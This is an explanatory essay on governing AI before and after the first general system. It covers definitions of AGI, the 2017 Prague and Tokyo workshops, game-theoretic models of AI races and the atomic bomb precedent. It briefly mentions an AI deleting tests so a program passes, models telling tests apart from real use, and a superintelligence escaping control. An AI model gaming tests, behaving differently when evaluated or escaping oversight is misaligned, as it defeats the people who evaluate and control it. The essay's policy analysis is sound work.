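# Governing AI before and after the first general AI system exists

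## The two periods and the two kinds of measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks, such as drafting a contract or finding a bug in a program, at least as well as people do. People who plan for AGI often divide the future into the periods before and after someone first has such a system. In the first period, the main questions are who will build AGI, how fast, and how carefully. In the second, they are what its holder will do, how everyone else can respond, and whether the system will stay under human control.

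The split suggests that governments and companies can either try to prevent a reckless competition before it produces a dangerous system or respond to the competition and its damage after they occur. Which approach deserves the effort depends partly on facts about the technology and partly on what the terms mean.

### The terms

The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's earlier use, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

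Later definitions differ in how capable the system must be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks" and calls such a system hypothetical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only most tasks, but compares the system with the most competent humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of an expert panel that used a much stricter definition. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that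 such a system exists. The median date was 2050.

The same system can be AGI to one reader and decades short of it to another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as a lasting dispute over a word, which more test results will not settle. Its example is from 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time). Both sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Anyone who says which period the world is in is therefore using a definition of AGI, even if they don't state it.

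Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, and this causes trouble. Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions; for example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Some of the most alarming things people expect after AGI, such as one country dominating all others, are really expectations about superintelligence. The gap between the first general system and the first superintelligent one could be decades or very short.

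How much time there is depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. In the full form of this process, a system would design and develop its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company had not reached that point, though it was already delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI. If the cycle speeds up enough, it leads to what Rendall and colleagues, among others, call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much in the world.

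An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. For example, a system told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Misalignment differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person asks.

An AI race is a competition to build powerful AI first, in which each side has a reason to give up safety for speed. Two pizzerias can fall into the same pattern. One promises delivery in thirty minutes and takes customers from the other, which then promises twenty-five. Soon riders from both are running red lights. Neither owner wants an accident, and both would be happier if both went back to forty minutes, but an owner who goes back alone loses orders. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of competition a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned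 that commercial incentives could start such a race and make the other risks of AI more acute.

A pizzeria that loses a delivery race tonight can try again tomorrow, and the town has a hospital for injured riders. Much of the argument about when to act on AI depends on whether AI would also allow a second chance after losing, or a way to treat the harm.

### The Prague workshop

An early and explicit statement of the two-period split came from a six-person workshop that the AI Roadmap Institute held in Prague on 29 May 2017. It took place at the head office of GoodAI, the general-AI research company that had founded the institute. Olga Afanasjeva, Marek Havrda, Martin Poliak and Jan Feyereisl came from GoodAI, and Feyereisl also represented the institute. The other two participants were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Martin Holec,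 from Masaryk University in Brno. No government or rival developer was represented. The workshop was meant to prepare a public contest, with prize money from GoodAI, for ideas on how to avoid an AI race.

In November 2017, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and four colleagues published their account of the day, *Avoiding the Precipice*. It separated a pre-AGI era from a post-AGI era, which begins when someone possesses the technology, and said the two present "significantly different problems". The six had spent most of the day on the earlier era because they thought avoiding a race "should be a preventative, rather than a curative effort". They did not list which problems belong to which era, but GoodAI had already drawn a chart of the choices facing the first company to build AGI.

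The participants' preference for prevention depends mainly on their expectation that the first general system's capabilities would grow exponentially, so that others could hardly catch up and the first mover's advantage would be decisive. (A lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.) They compared the technology to Pandora's box, which is hard to close once open. If they are right, the preference for prevention follows almost directly, because nobody else would have the power to apply a cure after the first system appears.

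But they gave no argument for the exponential growth except that it was expected, and none that a more capable system would lead to lasting power over everyone else. They also didn't ask whether prevention was feasible, which matters because even a mediocre cure is better than a prevention that fails. Their own reference list included a 2016 article in which E. M. Geist argued that it was already too late to stop an AI arms race and that the task was to manage it.

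In less than five months, the organisers came to treat preventing a race as one option among several. A follow-up workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017 brought together fourteen people, including Afanasjeva and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership reported from the workshop that it was perhaps undesirable to avoid the race, and better to "manage or guide it". On this view, competition can also increase effort and promote the best solutions. Alongside the winner-takes-all scenario, they described a "co-evolutionary" one, in which many developers at a similar level advance step by step, much as the Soviet Union and the United States did in the first stage of space exploration. They also planned to drop "race avoidance" from the contest's title.

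The Prague account also warns about false alarms, under the heading of the boy who cried wolf. Developers, safety researchers and investors each expect AGI at a different date. If some of them announce that it is close and it doesn't arrive, trust between the groups weakens and belief in an early arrival falls. When AGI really is close, people may then underestimate the risk that a rogue actor will deploy an unsafe system.

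This warning counts against the workshop's own preference more than the participants acknowledged. Preventive measures have to rely on forecasts, which produce false alarms, while remedies can wait for the event. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Prague participants partly addressed this by proposing to begin with problems that matter on any timeline, such as making the inner workings of AI systems intelligible. That work is useful even if the forecast is wrong. A measure that requires large sacrifices and helps only if AGI is near, such as halting development, lacks this advantage.

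### Where the periods may differ

If the second period does pose different problems, one difference should be the number of actors who matter. Under the Prague assumption there is only one, while in the co-evolutionary story there are several. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. If that gap held, other general systems would follow the first within about a year, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. But the gap might not hold, because with fast enough self-improvement, a few months could be enough for the leader to pull away.

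People can test a general AI system only in the second period, once it exists, and even then knowledge of it may improve mainly for whoever holds it. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question in mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that the proposed proof came from an internal model that OpenAI described as more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which the company had just released. The first general AI system could likewise exist for some time before outsiders hear of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing harder than it once was, even for those with access.

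Leverage may also shift from outsiders to the developer once AGI exists. A developer still trying to build AGI needs money, chips, staff and political tolerance, and whoever supplies these can attach conditions. The Tokyo participants recorded the assumption that such limits would easily control AGI and its creators, along with the counter-assumption that an AGI could earn money on the stock market. They also asked, without answering, how anyone would get the winner of a race to honour agreements made before it won. This is a difficult question for prevention, because a promise obtained early may no longer be enforceable when it has to be kept.

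A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, are already on other people's machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the spread of risk from such releases as irreversible. This is true even of models well below any strict definition of AGI, so irreversible steps can come long before the line between the two periods. That is a reason to doubt that the line marks the last chance to act.

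Finally, it matters who decides. Before AGI, many companies and governments each decide part of the outcome. Afterwards, one company's board or one government could make the choice alone. Rendall and colleagues argue that if a superintelligent system escaped control, it might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy.

### Preventing and remedying

A preventive measure stops a race or a harm before it happens, and a remedial measure contains or repairs one that has happened. The Prague term for remedial was "curative". A race is different from its harms, so it helps to ask which of them a measure is meant to prevent or repair.

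The pizzerias could have prevented the race by agreeing at the start never to advertise delivery times. Speed limiters on the scooters would have prevented most of the injuries but not the race. Once the race is under way, the town council can remedy it by banning time guarantees, and the hospital can remedy the harm by treating the injured.

Each of these has a counterpart in AI. To prevent a race, the Tokyo participants suggested that developers write the rules as if none of them knew who would succeed, so that it would be "okay to come second". A developer who expects a share of the benefits even after coming second has less reason to rush. To prevent a harm while rivals carry on, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait is meant to keep self-improvement from "accelerating out of control". Amodei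 himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

One remedy for a race already under way is pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability without stopping them. Amodei urged this in September 2026 so that work on preventing risks could keep up. To address harms, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* now treats societal resilience as a separate area alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Resilience includes patching vulnerable infrastructure faster and sharing reports of serious AI-enabled cyberattacks.

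Whether a measure counts as prevention or cure depends on the problem it addresses. Pacing is a cure for the race and a preventive measure against the harms the race might cause, so a person who rejects "cures" on the Prague principle and a person who favours them could both support it. Both kinds of measure are also possible in either period. People already repair damage from today's AI systems, and the holder of a first general system could still try to prevent a second race, to superintelligence. The Prague participants conflated the kind of measure with the period when they chose the pre-AGI era because they wanted prevention.

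As of December 2026, frontier models do expert work across much of mathematics and software. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the research-level tier of the FrontierMath test, but Amodei believes models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention, The Straits Times reports. People dispute whether the first period is over. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said in September that AGI was here, but some researchers disagree, and AGI Society notes that there is no generally accepted test to settle the question.

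## A mathematical model of a race to build the first system

The Prague participants wanted to prevent a race because they expected racers to neglect safety. Four years earlier, in *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had calculated how much safety competing teams would give up and what would make them give up less. The paper began as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Its model can be solved by hand, and many later models of AI races extend it or dispute one of its assumptions.

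### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the outcome, because only the winner's system runs.

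A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 would find a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would find it worse than a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much recklessness can affect who wins. A team that goes from complete safety to none adds exactly 1 to its score. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, so cutting corners rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, cutting corners decides almost every race.

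The assumption that safety slows development is reasonable for companies. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

### What the teams choose

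Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost arises in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway, where its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

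se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The same limit applies to the two formulas below.

If each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, weak teams and strong teams behave differently. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the most capable team always wins. A team with capability c then wins with probability (c/μ)^(n−1), the chance that all its rivals drew lower numbers. Lowering its safety by ε lets it overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) above its own, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. (The 1 − s′ is there because slightly more capable rivals are also slightly more careful, which holds their scores back.) Equating gain and cost as before, and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides, leaves

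se(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = c.

A solution of the form s = kc works if ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, so k = 1/(ne − e + 1) and the safety level is s = c/(ne − e + 1). Teams that know they are weak therefore take more risks than teams that know they are strong.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. If the leader has safety s and a capability advantage of Δ, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ to overtake it, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up behind, s = Δ/e. This level rises with the size of the lead and is zero when the two teams are tied.

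These three results agree with the published formulas. For the race with full knowledge, the paper explains its answer in only one sentence, and the comparison above supplies the missing step.

### Worked numbers

In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, if neither team knows either team's capability, safety s is 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If each team knows only its own capability c, the winner chooses a safety level of c/2. The winner's capability is the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1, which averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, which also averages 1/3, so the risk is again 67%.

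If the enmity is halved to 0.5, teams with no knowledge choose s = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, and the risk disappears. With private knowledge, the winner chooses c/1.5, which averages 4/9 and leaves a risk of 56%. With full knowledge, the leader chooses complete safety in the quarter of races where its lead is above 0.5 and 2Δ in the rest, which leaves a risk of 42%.

With five teams and e = 1, teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, choose s = 1/5, so the risk is 80%. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/5. The winner's capability averages 5/6, so its safety averages 1/6 and the risk is 83%. The risk is also 83% if the teams know each other's capabilities, because the winner's safety then equals its lead over the runner-up, which also averages 1/6.

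| Teams (n) | Weight of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The two zeros are not literal estimates of risk. Both occur exactly at the point where complete safety becomes an equilibrium. In the second row, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the risk from zero to 17%. The model also assumes that a team can achieve perfect safety by slowing down enough, but no developer knows how to do that.

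### What each preventive measure changes

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge, which lowers n, the number of teams. In every comparable pair of rows above, the risk is lower with two teams than with five. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

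Building trust, sharing discoveries and running joint projects all lower e, which helps in every version of the model. With two teams and no knowledge, lowering e can cut the risk from 50% to zero.

Raising μ lowers the reward for cutting safety. Doubling μ, as in the last row of the table, removes the risk among ignorant teams and halves it among teams that know only their own strength. But the technology largely determines μ, and the only way Armstrong and colleagues could suggest to raise it was to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

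Limiting what teams know about each other is less dependable than the paper's warning about "too much information" might suggest. Complete ignorance is always safest, but a developer can't return to it after seeing its own test scores. For teams that know their own capability, hiding their rivals' capability helps in the last row of the table and hurts in the second. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead nearly guarantees victory. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them and harder when they discover they are close. Secrecy also makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote, so limiting what teams know may increase enmity.

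The model also gives a good reason for a measure beyond these four, a rule that binds every team. In the two-team race with e = 1 and no knowledge, each team has an expected payoff of 0.25, which is a one-half chance of winning times a one-half chance that the AI works. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. Neither team chooses complete safety alone, because its rival could then win by being slightly less careful. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements to leave the equilibrium but don't model how anyone would enforce them.

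### The suicide region

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. In a model published in December 2025, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and even the prospect of a far worse disaster does not make them slow down.

Let V be the value of AGI if it works, π the probability that it does, I the cost of deploying it, and D what each state loses in a disaster. The state that deploys second gets a share S of the benefits. The payoffs are

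leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both lines because a misaligned AGI ruins both states whoever deployed it, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But a state expects to gain from deploying only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), a threshold that rises with D. Between the two thresholds is the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects a net loss.

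The region can be wide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winner takes everything (S = 0), AGI has an even chance of working, deployment subtracts 10 from the leader's payoff and a disaster subtracts 100 from each state's. Leading is better than following once V passes 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only when V is above 120. At V = 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each state prefers to lead. If a disaster subtracted 1,000 instead, V would have to exceed 1,020 for deployment to have a positive expected payoff, but the states would still start racing at 20.

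Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that held its fire in the Cold War could expect to survive, so the destructiveness of a war gave it a reason to wait. A January 2026 article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this contrast to the United States and China: both understand that the technology is unsafe, but they fear even more that the other will get it first.

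The paper predicts that voluntary pauses will fail because a promise changes none of the payoffs. If one state pauses and the other does not, the state that paused still suffers any disaster and gets no benefits if the other's AGI works. The paper also predicts that a warning shot, a limited accident that shows everyone the danger, would help little because it would only raise the states' estimate of D.

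A warning shot could even speed up the race if each state believes it is more careful than its rival. In the example, suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of working and its rival's only 40%. It then believes that deploying first reduces the expected harm from a disaster by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would now deploy for any positive V. The more it fears a disaster, the more this difference matters.

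The paper proposes changing the payoffs instead. A developer could post a deposit before deployment and forfeit it for releasing a system without an independent safety certificate. To produce the outcome that is best for both states together, the deposit would have to be 2D, or 200 in the example. The paper acknowledges that this is more than anyone could pay if D is the loss from global ruin. Sharing the benefits has the same effect once the follower's share is large enough, about 45% in the example.

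The pessimism about pauses depends on which options a state compares. At V = 60 the leader loses 30 and the follower 50, but if neither deploys, both get 0. A state that was sure its rival would hold off would therefore do better to hold off too. The cost of a disaster drops out of the comparison only if a state assumes that somebody is about to deploy, and an agreement with inspections is meant to make that assumption false. The authors accept that reliable monitoring would restore caution while the rival is far behind, but they expect a sprint when both get close. Their model shows why an unsupported promise is fragile, but it doesn't show that two states that can monitor each other are bound to race.

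### When rivals can watch each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models a race in which two firms advance until they choose to stop, and the danger comes only from advancing. When the danger is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described this preference in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined.

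If each firm sees at once that the other has stopped, the race ends by the point where a firm left alone in it would rather stop than extend its lead. Either firm can then stop, knowing that the other will follow. If news of a stop arrives very late, racing forever can also be an equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. The result also depends on trust. If each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is a fanatic who never stops, they race until disaster even though both are reasonable. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection doesn't always help, since it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

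A stop in this model is permanent, so nobody can pause in public and restart in secret, which makes agreement easier than it would be in practice. In a second model, from September, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms speed up, slow down and resume at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and risk appears whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it. The outcome depends on how large the risk is:

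- At low risk, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium and all-out racing no longer is.

In one of their illustrations, safety advances at half of the firms' top speed, so the intermediate range runs from an effective disaster rate of 0.5 to 1.0 per unit of time. Greater danger therefore deters racing here, unlike in the suicide region, because a firm that slows down changes the total risk and may change its rival's behaviour. In the December 2025 model, a state that declines to deploy simply suffers its rival's deployment.

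Hidden progress weakens this restraint. If outsiders see a model only when its developer deploys it, a longer delay before deployment lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate risk, a slowdown may survive short delays but not long ones. The apparent conflict with the 2013 warning about information arises because teams in that model choose only once, so knowing a rival's capability can only help them judge whether a gamble might succeed. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use that knowledge to match a rival's restraint.

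In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) also models the race as a repeated game, and criticises the 2013 paper for offering no mechanism to stabilise cooperation. In Young's model, developers keep cooperating if shared knowledge is valuable enough, audits are affordable and punishment is credible. But the proof relies on a theorem for games in which everyone observes everything, while the model's audits catch a cheat only 80% of the time. Cooperation of this kind also requires a next round in which to punish cheats, and there would be none if the first win gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage.

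### Shared danger and partial prizes

In the 2013 model, a single score determines who wins everything, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) relaxes both assumptions. Arriving early improves a company's odds of commercial leadership but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Every company's research adds to a shared risk of disaster, and a disaster at any one company ruins them all. The model follows the companies from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

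In the baseline, three racing companies cover that distance in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the time to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the probability would be 47%. When companies race, the probability is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. The older model also found that more competitors increase the danger.

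These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would race at that speed. The differences between policies are more informative than the absolute figures. For instance, requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the probability only to 54%, because the companies keep racing and put the rest of their computing power into faster research, which offsets part of the benefit.

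Gan also finds that companies would slow to the jointly best pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead. The openness Armstrong and colleagues warned about is different, because it reveals who is ahead without removing the lead, which can provoke a gamble. Real publication is slower and less complete than this, and it also reaches foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a limited version for states, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in return.

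*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In its model, more firms lead to more speed and less safety. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, much as in the suicide region. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. When there are few firms, restricting resources such as computing power can backfire in this model, because a firm with more resources may put some of them into safety.

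The two models differ over what one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's baseline, the others don't respond when one company slows down a little, and they only partly match a large slowdown. Rivals' reactions depend on how large the prize is compared with what every survivor keeps. Nobody has measured this, so a company that slows down alone can't count on rivals to follow.

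### States, and the time after the win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2013 model to two states choosing whether to race to superintelligence or pause. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. Depending on the size of that harm, both states race, both pause, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. Pausing can therefore be in a state's own interest, and this is more likely when winning brings a smaller advantage or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up.

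None of these models covers what the winner does after winning. Armstrong and colleagues reduce that period to three payoffs: 1 for the winner, 1 − e for the losers, and 0 for everyone if there is a disaster. Gan counts danger only until the most advanced system arrives, assuming that a system still under control by then can help make its successors safe. Fudenberg and Koh's September model has no finish line, and capability that is ahead of safety keeps creating risk even while both firms pause, but neither firm ever gains the power to stop the other.

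This omission also affects the preventive measures, because a team's enmity, e, depends partly on how it expects to fare under a rival's AGI. The Tokyo participants' proposal to make second place acceptable would therefore lower e before anyone builds a system, provided that the likely losers trust the winner to share. With two teams and full knowledge, halving e lowers the risk from 67% to 42%.

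## The atomic bomb before and after 1945

Models of an AI race end when somebody wins, but the history of the atomic bomb also shows what happened afterwards. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one for the next four years. That makes the bomb the closest precedent for a first general AI system, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, has published two histories of it written with AI in mind. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) mainly covers the years before the first explosion. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) mainly covers the later attempts to control the bomb.

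### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

A nuclear explosion depends on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles called neutrons, which split more atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of this in 1933. He told few people and gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Nobody yet knew of an atom that would split this way. In December 1938, Otto Hahn discovered in Germany that uranium atoms split, and published the result almost immediately.

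Szilard expected other physicists to see what he had seen. He decided to ask the two most likely to do so, Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all worked out the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Fermi held back his results after a struggle. Joliot-Curie's team refused and, in April 1939, published measurements showing that fission releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. A week later, a secret meeting on fission took place in Germany, and the war office there started a nuclear project.

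The attempt needed everyone's consent, and it failed because one team wanted credit for its own work. Even full agreement would probably have gained only a little time, since the idea was easy to find once physicists knew about fission.

Szilard had more success with later results. He persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite works well in a reactor, and another physicist, Louis Turner, to withhold a paper on what became the plutonium bomb. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. It is hard to know how much secrecy contributed to the German mistake, because Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in 1940 and the Germans seem to have missed it. Soviet scientists also concluded from the silence that the United States was working on a bomb, because the names of prominent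 American physicists had disappeared from the journals.

### Racing a rival that was not close

Many scientists joined the British and American programmes because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, explained in his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb only so that Germany would not dare to use one. As in the suicide region, the fear that a rival would build the weapon anyway outweighed its danger.

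Ord considers the fear reasonable. Germany had given its programme political support early, and by April 1942 its physicists had a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But the physicists didn't press for a much larger effort, the programme lost priority, and it never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. The United States made its own major commitment in September 1942. It was racing a German programme that had already stalled, and it went on to spend $1.83 billion and employ about 125,000 people at the peak.

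The Allies did surprisingly little to find out about the German bomb programme. They had thought it important enough to sabotage, but they sent agents into Germany to look for evidence only after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Better intelligence in 1942 or 1943 might have removed the main reason for haste. By the end of 1944 it was too late to save much money, since about two-thirds of the cost went into building plants and half of all spending came in 1944.

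Rotblat resigned in late 1944 when he learned that the Germans had long since given up on building a bomb. In an interview quoted in the biographical account *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had already doubted that his presence was justified but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In *Retrospective*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. The authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to a summary of another interview in the online archive Digital Commonwealth. His colleagues therefore had little chance to debate whether the same reasons applied to them.

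By then the project had other purposes. The bomb might end the war with Japan without an invasion, and before the Soviet Union could claim a share in the victory. It might also strengthen the American position in Europe. James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason. The episode suggests that a race may continue after the rival drops out, because by then many people have other reasons to finish.

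The post *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues that without the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at about the same time. That is possible, but rivals would also have lacked two advantages that the project gave them. Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years, and the bombing of Hiroshima proved to every government that money spent on a bomb would not be wasted.

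### The Franck Report

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Churchill rejected the idea. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe write that the main effect was to make Roosevelt think Bohr might be a security risk.

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the government a longer argument. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. They expected an arms race to begin by the morning after the first demonstration, and estimated that other countries would then need three or four years to overcome the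 American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

Franck and colleagues argued that if international control was achievable, a surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy the trust it required, so the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If control was not achievable, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner. Their recommendation against early use in war therefore held in both cases. But they conceded that waiting and keeping the bomb secret could increase other countries' distrust, and that enough information might leak to start the race anyway.

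The scientists also described how control could work. An international board could ration uranium ore, or it could allow unlimited production and account for every pound. They thought a treaty without inspections would not be enough, since no country could stake its existence on another's signature. Military censors later altered the text. One changed "million" to "thousand" where the scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb. *The Uncensored Franck Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the changes.

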